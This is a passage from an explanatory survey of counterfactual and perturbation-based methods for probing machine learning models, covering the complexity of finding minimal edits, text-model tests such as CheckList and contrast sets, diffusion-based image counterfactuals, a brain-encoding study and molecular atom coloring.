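A search returns the smallest edit it has found, but a smaller one may exist. Khouna and colleagues report that approximate methods for tree ensembles regularly return edits far larger than necessary, sometimes more than 10 times as large.

A fast algorithm can guarantee the smallest edit for some models but probably not for others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proved that the problem is easy for a perceptron (a single weighted sum with a threshold) but NP-complete for networks with several layers. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

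The 2026 overview *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* also lists the problem as easy for decision trees and for models whose output never falls when an input rises. The problem is hard for graph neural networks, tree ensembles and most nearest-neighbor models (which copy the answers of similar training examples). It can also be hard for models that look simple. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) found that the problems that are easy for decision trees become intractable for decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that the problem becomes tractable for tree ensembles if the number of trees is small.

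Finding an approximate answer is also hard. The 2026 overview proves this for tree ensembles, nearest-neighbor models and networks with a single hidden layer, all with yes-or-no inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter's formula. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the model, so that finding an input that produces the target output would solve the puzzle.

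These are worst cases, and models trained on real data can be much easier. Khouna and colleagues found provably nearest edits for most of their 100-tree ensembles within seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues used an exact solver on small neural networks with 7 to 60 input features. It guarantees that changing only some of the features in its edit would not be enough, although a different edit might change fewer. They compared it with three approximate methods on 3,755 predictions:

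| Method | Predictions with a valid edit | Average number of features changed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 2.1 | 0.3 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 s |
| Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 s |
| Wachter's method | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 s |

Wachter's method probably changes so many features because a gradient search rarely leaves any of them at exactly its original value. DiCE did about as well as the exact solver here, but it doesn't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest.

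The networks in this comparison had at most 1,121 weights, while image classifiers and language models have millions or billions. For models that large, one query can confirm that an edit flips the output, but in practice nobody can confirm that it is the smallest edit that does. The 2026 overview suggests accepting a reasonable edit in most applications. Where people are entitled to the smallest one, a different kind of model may be needed.

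## How are text models probed?

Text consists of separate symbols, so an experimenter can't change it gradually, as they can when blurring a photograph, and even a tiny edit can reverse its meaning. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a classifier got wrong: "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Deleting "not" turns the review into fluent praise, while deleting "masterpiece" leaves an off-distribution input, "A of how not to make a movie".

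### Tokens, words, sentences and concepts

Language models read text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments, such as "master" and "piece" in "masterpiece". The software library Interpreto, which Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present in *INTERPRETO*, can score tokens, words or sentences. It scores words by default because fragments are often hard to interpret.

The choice of unit affects what an experimenter can find. Scoring the review word by word might show that "masterpiece" raises the output and "not" lowers it. Treating "how not to make a movie" as one unit shows the effect of the whole phrase but hides the role of "not". If the units are sentences, the review is a single unit, and the experimenter can find only that the review as a whole affects the classification.

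Some factors, which researchers call concepts, are not units of text. For example, a restaurant review can convey that the food was good by praising the lobster, mentioning a second helping, or both. Changing a concept may therefore require edits in several places.

### Deleting and substituting words

Replacing a word can keep a sentence grammatical where deleting it would not. Changing "masterpiece" to "demonstration" gives "A demonstration of how not to make a movie", which is still negative but no longer contains a word of praise. If the classifier now labels the review correctly, "masterpiece" was causing the error. The result depends on the substitute, though, and "disaster" would test something else because it also adds a negative word.

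A language model can suggest substitutes that fit the context. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used RoBERTa to replace neutral words in tweets about airlines with other neutral words, such as "the" with "our". These substitutions should not affect the sentiment, but they changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers in 9.4% to 16.2% of test cases. So if a single substitution changes a classifier's prediction, the experimenter should also try a few substitutions that ought to make no difference.

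Gradient-based methods avoid editing the text. A text model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and these numbers can change smoothly. Integrated gradients can therefore follow a path from a blank embedding to the real one, but most points on that path do not correspond to any word.

Dhaini and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on film reviews, and none was best on every measure. Even among the four measures of faithfulness, plain gradients came first on only two, while LIME and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT came first on one each.

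### Controlled pairs written by hand

People can make edits that word-level methods would miss. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit test examples slightly, in ways that would usually change the correct answer. One example says that an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events, so a model's answer about their order should change too.

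A contrast set is a group of such variants around one original input. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every variant right. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of four variants, and its errors were independent, it would be consistent on only 66% of the sets.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets to expose shortcuts that ordinary test sets miss. In one well-known dataset, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the word "cat" almost never appears when the answer is yes. The test data have the same pattern, so a model can exploit it there too. Accuracy was up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. In many cases, roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

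The experts wrote their edits without looking at a model's outputs, so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal that a model has the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has the right one, since nobody can write every possible variant.

CheckList, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, produces tests in bulk. The experimenter writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot, and the software generates every combination. Ten entries per slot would give 1,000 sentences. There are three types of test:

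- A minimum functionality test checks simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

The last two are controlled pairs, and they don't require anyone to label the original text. These were some of the failure rates in late 2019, when three of the models were commercial services:

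| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The last row covers many sentences of that form. BERT failed 84.8% of them despite scoring 92.7% on a standard sentiment test, which evidently contained few such sentences. These figures are now dated, but the method works on any model. In a user study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

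### Minimal edits written by a program

Wachter's method finds a minimal edit by changing the input in small steps towards a different output. A word such as "superb" cannot be turned into another English word in small steps, so programs that search for minimal edits in text have to propose whole words.

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), which Ross, Marasović and Peters introduced in 2020, first trains a language model to fill gaps in texts with a given label. To edit a review that a classifier calls positive, it then works as follows:

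1. Use the classifier's gradients to rank the words by importance.
2. Blank out a certain share of the words, starting with the most important.
3. Ask the language model to fill the gaps so that the review becomes negative, and run the classifier on several of the results.
4. If one of them flips the output, try again with fewer gaps. Otherwise, try more.

Given "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", MiCE might blank out "superb" and have a language model fill in "wooden". The language model uses the words around the gap, so the result is usually fluent. But MiCE does not guarantee the smallest edit, and it needs gradients.

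Polyjuice, from 2021, is a language model trained to write many variations of a sentence without aiming for a particular output from the model under study. The experimenter can specify the type of change, such as a negation or a different quantity, and then runs the model under study on the variations to see which ones change its output. This can reveal weaknesses nobody thought to test, but someone has to judge what each variation changed and what the right answer is now.

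### Changing one concept

Newer language models can make such edits without special training. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept in a restaurant review, such as the service, and keep other specified concepts the same. The original and edited reviews form a controlled pair.

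The language model may also change something else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Then they told GPT-4o to rewrite every review, switching its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which could affect it.

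One review with typos in 30% of its words began with "It" and scored −7.6. The rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. The typos lowered the original's score by 2 points, but comparing the two reviews suggests that starting with a vowel did.

To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, changing the opening back to "It". Like the first rewrite, this version has no typos and scored −5.6. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives an effect of 0, which is correct. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero across the whole dataset, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly wrong.

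A major advantage of this method is that researchers don't need to list the unwanted changes. But those changes cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o added exclamation marks when making a review positive but not when making it negative, the second rewrite would not remove the bias. Reber and colleagues also assume that the effect of the unwanted changes on the reward model's score doesn't depend on the concept they are testing.

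Rewriting is cheap enough to use routinely. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of an answer's length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Much of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other differences between the answers.

### Benchmarks with measured effects

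To test methods that estimate a concept's effect, researchers need cases in which they already know the effect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created the first large collection of such cases with natural text, *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowd workers to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. For example, a worker could rewrite "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to make the lobster terrible or the waiter friendly. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, and five checked which concepts it expressed.

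For any classifier, the measured effect of a concept on one review is:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between its prediction and the measured effect. The collection also makes it possible to compare a classifier with human readers. These are the average changes in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive:

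| Concept | Human ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service affects the classifier's ratings by almost half a star more than it affects people's, which ordinary accuracy figures would not show.

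Most of the explanation methods tested performed worse than a very simple one called matching. To estimate the effect of better service, matching finds another review that has good service but is otherwise similar in its concepts, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

Gat and colleagues then found that edits by a language model did much better than matching. Averaged over five classifiers and 24 concept changes, the error was 0.30 for ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt and 0.52 for the best matching method. A small model trained on the crowd workers' edits did slightly better than ChatGPT, at 0.28. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster because it doesn't generate text.

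Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, suspected that the language models did well partly because they edit text the way crowd workers do. Their own benchmark replaces the crowd workers with a simulated world. For a job application, it works like this:

1. A set of equations generates the applicant's characteristics. For example, gender affects education and work experience, and random numbers supply the remaining variation.
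2. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from these characteristics, following a randomly chosen outline and invented personal background.
3. To change the applicant's gender, the program sets the new value, keeps all the random numbers, and recalculates everything that depends on gender.
4. GPT-4o writes a new statement with the same outline and background. The researchers set it to choose the most likely word every time, so chance plays no part in the difference between the two statements.

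There are 998 pairs of job applications, 932 pairs of medical forum posts and 1,317 pairs of interviews with nurses about their risk of violence at work. The texts average more than 300 words, and each simulated world has at least eight concepts, compared with four in the restaurant reviews.

This time the ranking reversed. Edits by a language model had an average error of 0.55, while the best of the matching methods had 0.34. That method trains a network on the same prediction task and treats two texts as similar if the network represents them similarly. Toker and colleagues also checked how often each method correctly identified which of two changes affected an output more. Matching was right 74% of the time and the edits 49%, about the same as guessing.

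I think this result is weaker evidence against edited text than it seems. In the simulated world, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, and a language model editing the statement doesn't have the equations that determine by how much. Its edits are therefore poor estimates of the total effect of gender in that world. But someone auditing a hiring model usually wants to know whether it would treat the same qualifications differently under a woman's name, which requires keeping the education fixed. Toker and colleagues measure a different effect, so their benchmark can't show which method is better for such an audit.

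They also report that GPT-4o was much less sensitive to demographic concepts than models trained on the simulated data, probably because its developers worked to reduce bias. This was true for gender and age in both the job applications and the interviews, but GPT-4o was more sensitive to a nurse's race than any of the other four models. Its score was 0.72, while the true effect in the simulation was 0.48.

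### Turning a changed paragraph into a number

So far the output has been a label or a score. If a model writes a summary, the experimenter needs a way to measure how much the summary changes when part of the article is removed.

One option is to score the input words separately for each output token. Interpreto does this and produces a grid of input words against output tokens. The user selects an output token to see which input words influenced it. This is precise but laborious for a long answer.

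Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, instead reduce the whole answer to one number. If the model reveals its probabilities, they keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model is to write it after reading the altered input:

S = average over the answer's tokens of log p(token, given the altered input and the answer's earlier tokens)

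If removing a passage lowers S from −0.2 to −2.3 (invented numbers), the passage gets a score of 2.1. Many commercial models return only text, so the alternative is to have the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original.

In one example, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and is asked where she was born. It answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model replies that the information is not in the text, and the similarity to its original answer is 0.01. If the text says only "Born in Houston", the model leaves out "and raised", and the similarity drops to 0.4 even though the answer is still right. A similarity score can make a change of wording look important.

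The choice of measure affects the explanation. On one set of news summaries, the attribution scores from two similar text-based measures had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other, but neither correlated above 0.6 with the scores from probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend probabilities where they are available, because the resulting explanations performed best when judged by the other measures. But in a study with 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought a text-based measure explained the summaries better, and 35% chose probabilities.

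### From long passages down to phrases

Testing every word of a long article takes many queries, and each query makes a large model write or evaluate a whole answer. MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose, starts with large units and divides only the important ones:

1. Split the input into paragraphs or sentences.
2. Remove units and calculate an attribution score for each.
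3. Select the few highest-scoring units that also exceed a threshold.
4. Split these into phrases or words, leave the other units whole, and calculate the scores again.

For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing each word in turn requires 800 queries. Removing each sentence in turn requires only 40. If the method then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into words, it has 37 sentences and 60 words left to test, which brings the total to 137 queries. However, two sentences that contain the same fact can both score near zero, so the method may never split them into words.

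MExGen can calculate the scores by removing one unit at a time or by using modified versions of LIME and SHAP. Its version of LIME uses about five to ten queries per unit, while standard LIME uses thousands regardless of the text's length. The modified version also removes only a few units at once so that the text stays close to the original.

To compare methods, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of each input first, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. With Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, the modified SHAP scored 57.0, removing one unit at a time scored 54.9, and an existing version of SHAP for text scored 38.5. MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Removing one unit at a time never scored much lower than the more elaborate methods, so it is a sensible place to start.

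They also asked language models themselves to rank the parts of the input. MExGen's rankings were better in every comparison, though the lead was sometimes small with the large model DeepSeek-V3 (14.1 against 13.5 on one set of news articles).

### Passages that matter together

Some questions require two passages. One might name the director of a film and another the town where that director was born. Suppose the model's output is 1 if it gives the right town and 0 otherwise. The joint effect of passages A and B, beyond their separate effects, is:

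interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

If the model needs both passages, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either passage is enough because both contain the answer, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the effects simply add up, it is 0.

A context with 1,000 passages has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 units, but SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and removes passages in patterns based on the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to locate a few errors in a long message. An algorithm then works out from the outputs which interactions are present.

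SPEX still needs tens of thousands of queries, which is a lot for a large model. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published later in 2025, uses about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when three passages matter together, some of the pairs and single passages among them usually matter too. The method removes random sets of passages, trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the language model's output from which passages remain, and extracts the interactions from the trees. In tests on four datasets, it predicted the model's outputs about 20% more accurately than methods that give each unit a single score.

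Both methods can miss interactions that break their assumptions, such as three passages that matter only together. However, checking a reported interaction takes few queries. For a pair of passages, the experimenter can remove each one separately and then both together, leaving the rest of the context in place, and put the outputs into the formula above.

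## How are image models probed?

Single pixels mean little to people, and the smallest pixel changes that flip a classifier's prediction are usually too faint to see. Experimenters therefore need to make changes that people can recognize.

The simplest method is to cover a region of the image, but the choice of region limits what the probe can find. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, asks whether a classifier recognizes a cow by its body or by the grass around it. Superpixels can separate the two, while a large square patch might cover some of both. For similar species, even a whole animal is too large a region. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, show a bird that a classifier could correctly call a Laysan albatross or wrongly call a frigatebird. Ordinary heat maps highlight much the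 same area for both labels, so they don't show which part of the bird caused the mistake.

Covering patches of an image can't explain an output that depends on the color, texture or sharpness of the whole picture, as with the sepia-toned photographs labeled "retro". *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with scanned documents, where a classifier may rely on the font or the page layout. A heat map also shows which region mattered but not which feature of it. If the map highlights a mouth, the cause could be the mouth's color, its shape or the visible teeth.

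Generative editing avoids these limits by producing a complete new picture. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) gives the example of turning a chest X-ray without a pacemaker into a realistic X-ray that clearly shows one and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. The method searches for a minimal edit and uses an image generator to keep the result plausible.

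### Early generators

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which uses a GAN (generative adversarial network). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate pictures and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The generating network learns internal settings that control properties of the picture. An experimenter can change a setting and run the probed classifier on the new picture.

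An ordinary GAN may never learn the details that a particular classifier uses. If it doesn't reproduce the faint signs of a disease, nobody can use it to explain a classifier that detects them. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the GAN's training. It gives the generator the classifier's intended output and penalizes the generator when the classifier responds differently to a photograph and the generator's copy of it.

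StylEx needs a new GAN for every new classifier. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, consider this too computationally demanding to be practical for explaining several large models. They add that the StylEx paper does not show that the method works on ImageNet, a photograph collection with hundreds of very different classes.

### Steering a diffusion model

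Diffusion models made it possible to use one generator for many classifiers. During training, the software adds random noise to real photographs, and a network learns to estimate the noise. At noise level t, each pixel value is:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from 1 (no noise) towards 0 (only noise) as t rises. Given an estimate of the noise, one can solve this equation for the original value. Suppose a is 0.64, the original value is 0.8 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. A network that estimates the noise as 0.4 would recover (0.94 − 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, which is close to the true value of 0.8. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time.

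Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use this process for minimal edits. Their method, DiME, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original photograph, but stop at step 60 of 200, so that the coarse structure survives.
2. From the current noisy picture, run the diffusion model all the way to a clean picture.
3. Run the classifier on the clean picture. Calculate one gradient that raises the probability of the target class and another that makes the picture look more like the original.
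4. Remove one step of noise from the noisy picture while moving it slightly in the combined direction of these gradients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. If the classifier's output has not flipped, give the target class more weight and start again.

DiME includes the second step because the classifier learned from clean photographs, so noisy ones are off-distribution. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to the noisy pictures, only 19.7% of the edits flipped its output, compared with 97.9% for the full method. But the second step makes DiME slow. Cleaning the picture takes 60 runs of the diffusion model at first, then 59, then 58, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 per edit.

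On celebrity photographs, the DiME method flipped 97.6% of the outputs of a classifier for smiling and 98.9% for youth. After an edit to the smile, a face recognition network still matched 98.3% of the faces to the same person. Researchers usually measure realism with FID, which compares the statistics of the edited pictures with those of real ones (lower is better). DiME scored 3.17 for smiling, while an older method, DiVE, scored 36.8 with a flip rate of 92.0%. However, a method that hardly changes the photographs also gets a good FID score.

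### Faster steering

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, removes the noise only once. At each step it uses the equation above to estimate the clean picture directly, then runs the classifier on the estimate. It starts halfway through the noise and changes the picture in this direction:

0.1 × (direction that favors the target class) − 0.15 × (direction that increases the distance from the original)

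DVCE scales both directions to length 1, which lets the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers.

Following a classifier's gradients alone fails on ordinary classifiers, because their gradients lead to tiny changes that resemble adversarial examples. Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE) therefore adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients point towards visible features. DVCE follows the second classifier's gradient if it is within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study, and otherwise uses the closest direction that is. Any direction within 90° of the studied classifier's gradient still raises the target probability if the step is small enough.

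Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with a search directly on the pixels and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they adapted. They used all three to explain a classifier that was itself resistant to attacks, so DVCE didn't need the helper. Twenty machine learning researchers also judged a sample of the edits.

| Method | Total pixel change | Target probability | FID | Judged to show the target class | Judged realistic |
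|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 12,799 | 0.932 | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% |
| Pixel search | 5,139 | 0.945 | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 0.825 | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% |

DVCE had the best FID, but people found only about a third of its edits realistic. They rated more of Blended Diffusion's edits realistic, partly because they could call a picture realistic even if it didn't show the target class.

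Later methods reduced the computation further. FastDiME replaces DiME's repeated cleaning with information from an already denoised picture. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version of DVCE that edits a compressed representation of the picture instead of its pixels. LDCE, introduced in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), also works on a compressed representation, and it replaces the helper with a filter. A diffusion model that accepts class names or text has its own direction for turning a picture into a rose, for example. The filter compares this direction with the classifier's in each patch and ignores the classifier wherever the angle between them is too large.

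### When a flip is not an explanation

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that research on counterfactual image edits had concentrated too much on realism and closeness to the original image. They consider it more important that an edit correctly reveals what a classifier relies on than that it looks good. They want edits to reflect the classifier's main behavior instead of its local quirks, to change few things at once, and to show several different ways of flipping the output.

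Their method, SCE, has a mechanism for each aim. It trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, which reduces the chance of exploiting a quirk of the classifier. After every step, it resets parts of the picture to their original pixels. When it looks for a second edit, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

To test for quirks, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the classifier and checked whether each successful edit also flipped the second network's prediction. In one experiment, they added a copyright tag to face photographs so that the tag was correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on the photographs. They also used the edits to correct the training data, retrained the classifier, and measured what share of its errors on photographs without the correlation disappeared. ACE in the table is another diffusion-based method.

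| Method | Flipped the classifier | Share of those that also flipped the imitation | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped the classifier almost as often as SCE did, but only about 11% of all its attempts also worked on the imitation, so its flip rate alone is misleading. The imitation test somewhat favors SCE, since SCE searches with an imitation of its own. The last column is better evidence because it measures accuracy on photographs.

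SCE found two ways to flip the output of a classifier for blond hair. One was to darken the hair, and the other was to make the face look more masculine, for example by adding a beard. The second suggests that the classifier was using gender as a shortcut.

### Editing one concept at a time

SCE is slow, and its blocking works by region, so it struggles to separate two properties that occupy the same pixels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a different approach. A visual foundation model is a large network, such as CLIP, that turns any picture into a list of numbers that many classifiers can use. Their method, DiDAE, edits this list:

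1. Run the foundation model on the photograph to get its list of numbers.
2. Find the noise from which a diffusion model would recreate the photograph, given that list. The noise preserves details such as pose and layout.
3. Choose one direction from a dictionary of directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept.
4. Move the list along that direction as far as the values in real photographs go.
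5. Have the diffusion model draw the picture again from the same noise and the new list.
6. Run the classifier on the result.

No step in making an edit requires gradients, so DiDAE is much faster. These are the results for a blond-hair classifier whose training data had a strong correlation between hair color and gender:

| Method | Edits that flipped the output and transferred to other models | Edits per second | Errors removed by retraining |
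|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 0.02 | 16.0% |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 1.5 | 13.1% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 0.02 | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 14.3 | 35.5% |

SCE flips the output more reliably than DiDAE, but its edits were less useful for repairing this classifier. On simple artificial pictures of squares, SCE did better, removing 90.6% of the errors compared with 77.0% for DiDAE. DiDAE made 47.8 edits per second there, about 2,400 times as many as SCE.

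DiDAE can also find shortcuts that nobody suspected. Researchers applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. They ranked each direction by how many of its edits flipped the classifier's prediction and also changed the intended concept, according to a second check with the foundation model. The top direction altered the body of the car, which is a legitimate basis for the classification. The second was rail tracks, with 40 such flips, and the third was graffiti. Researchers already knew about the graffiti shortcut, but the tracks were a new finding, and the classifier even labeled an empty track as a freight car.

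After one round of retraining against the tracks, the average accuracy over pictures with and without them rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, many of the edits recomposed the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so changes other than the rails may have contributed to the flips.

In a stricter test, the researchers filtered the training pictures so that a jet of water identified the fireboats, and DiDAE ranked this planted shortcut first. Checking the finished pictures was essential because a calculation on the lists of numbers overestimated the flips. It predicted 309 for a direction labeled "hertfordshire", the second-highest count, but only four passed the checks, compared with 92 of 444 for the water jet.

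### Does the edit reflect the classifier or the generator?

When an edit darkens blond hair and adds a beard, the beard may have helped flip the output, or the generator may have added it only because beards and dark hair often occur together in its training pictures. Edits can also miss a feature that affects the output, since a generator can't show a feature it never learned to draw.

Augustin and colleagues try to prevent the first problem by using a diffusion model with no class information, so that the features of the target class have to come from the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues ran the diffusion model in their method, DiME, without any guidance from the classifier, and the classifier's decision still flipped for 8.6% of the outputs. This control shows that the guidance causes most of DiME's flips, but not that every visible change in a successful edit contributed to the flip.

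DVCE's helper creates a similar problem. Farid and colleagues object that the helper influences the edits, so the edits don't purely explain the classifier. When the helper's direction falls outside the 30° limit, the combined direction is 0.87 parts classifier and 0.5 parts helper. The classifier's part alone produces hardly any visible change, and with a limit of 15° or less, the edits often lacked features of the target class. Much of what a person sees may therefore come from the helper. But Augustin and colleagues tried three helpers, and the edits varied no more between helpers than between random seeds. This result weakens the objection only if the three helpers don't share the same tendencies.

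LDCE's filter doesn't fully solve the problem either. It removes the helper, but it also blocks the classifier's influence wherever that conflicts with the diffusion model's representation of the target class. If a classifier recognized smiles by a copyright tag, the filter could hide the fault an experimenter would want to find.

Jeanneret and colleagues checked whether the attributes that change together in DiME's edits are also correlated in the data. A generator could reproduce those correlations whether or not the classifier uses them, so this proposed measure of success can give high scores that reflect the generator's tendencies.

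As with edits to tabular data, the most direct check is to undo one change, such as the beard, and run the classifier again. Saifullah and colleagues automate this for documents by restoring patches of the original page where the changes don't matter for the new class. Restoring patches can't separate changes that overlap, such as a new font and a new text color. DiDAE's one-concept edits can separate them in principle, but only if the dictionary's directions correspond to separate concepts.

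Dropping the generator is not a good alternative. Without it, the share of SCE's flips that also worked on the imitation fell from 96.1% to 41.4% on the pictures of squares.

### Testing a model of the brain

Neuroscientists can use the same kind of editing on networks that predict brain activity. In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) trained such a network on brain scans of four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs three times. It predicts the responses of 83,071 voxels, pieces of brain of about one cubic millimeter each. On average, it explained about 30% of the variation in a voxel's response.

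For a given voxel and photograph, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the 50 pieces of the image representation that contributed most to the prediction. They translated these into words, and a language model summarized the words as a short description, such as a feature of a face. An image editor then removed the described feature from a photograph with a strong response or inserted it into one with a weak response, and the network predicted the response to the edited picture. They scored each insertion like this:

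score = (prediction for edited picture − prediction for weak picture) ÷ (prediction for strong picture − prediction for weak picture)

If the predictions are 0.2 for the weak picture, 1.0 for the strong one and 0.6 for the edited one (invented numbers), the score is 0.5, because the insertion closed half of the gap between the weak and strong predictions.

As expected, removing features lowered the predicted responses and inserting them raised them. The researchers also inserted features derived from randomly chosen pieces of the strong photograph, and these scored significantly lower. This is a good control for the generator's tendencies because the same editor made both kinds of picture, so any general effect of editing should have appeared in both.

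They then combined the descriptions from many photographs into one profile per voxel. Edits based on these profiles changed the predictions even more. In a region known to respond to faces, one voxel's profile emphasized uniforms, another's hair and glasses, and a third's animal faces.

Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that the editor sometimes adds things nobody requested and that their evidence is causal only for the network. Testing whether the voxels themselves respond this way would require showing the edited pictures to people in a scanner.

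## How are molecular models probed?

Molecular models predict properties such as whether a compound dissolves in water, damages DNA or reaches the brain. The main difficulty in probing them is that a careless edit to a molecule may produce one that cannot exist.

A molecular model usually reads a molecule as either a string of symbols or a graph. In SMILES, a common string notation, acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) is CC(=O)O. Each letter is an atom, "=" marks a double bond, the brackets enclose a side branch, and the reader fills in the hydrogen atoms. A graph lists the atoms and the bonds between them.

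Edits can easily make either form invalid. If an experimenter deletes one bracket from CC(=O)O, the string no longer represents a molecule. Replacing the O after "=" with F, for fluorine, gives a readable string but an impossible molecule, because fluorine normally forms only one bond. Random changes to a graph can just as easily violate an atom's valency, the number of bonds it can form.

### Coloring atoms

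The simplest probe is occlusion of individual atoms. The experimenter masks one atom at a time, so the model gets no information about it, and then colors the atoms by their attribution scores.

Chemists use these pictures to decide which part of a compound to change, so the colors shouldn't depend much on how the model was built. Sheridan (2019) tested this in *Interpretation of QSAR Models by Coloring Atoms* with 20 combinations of modeling method and molecular description. The colors varied much more than the predictions did, so two models with similar accuracy can highlight different atoms.

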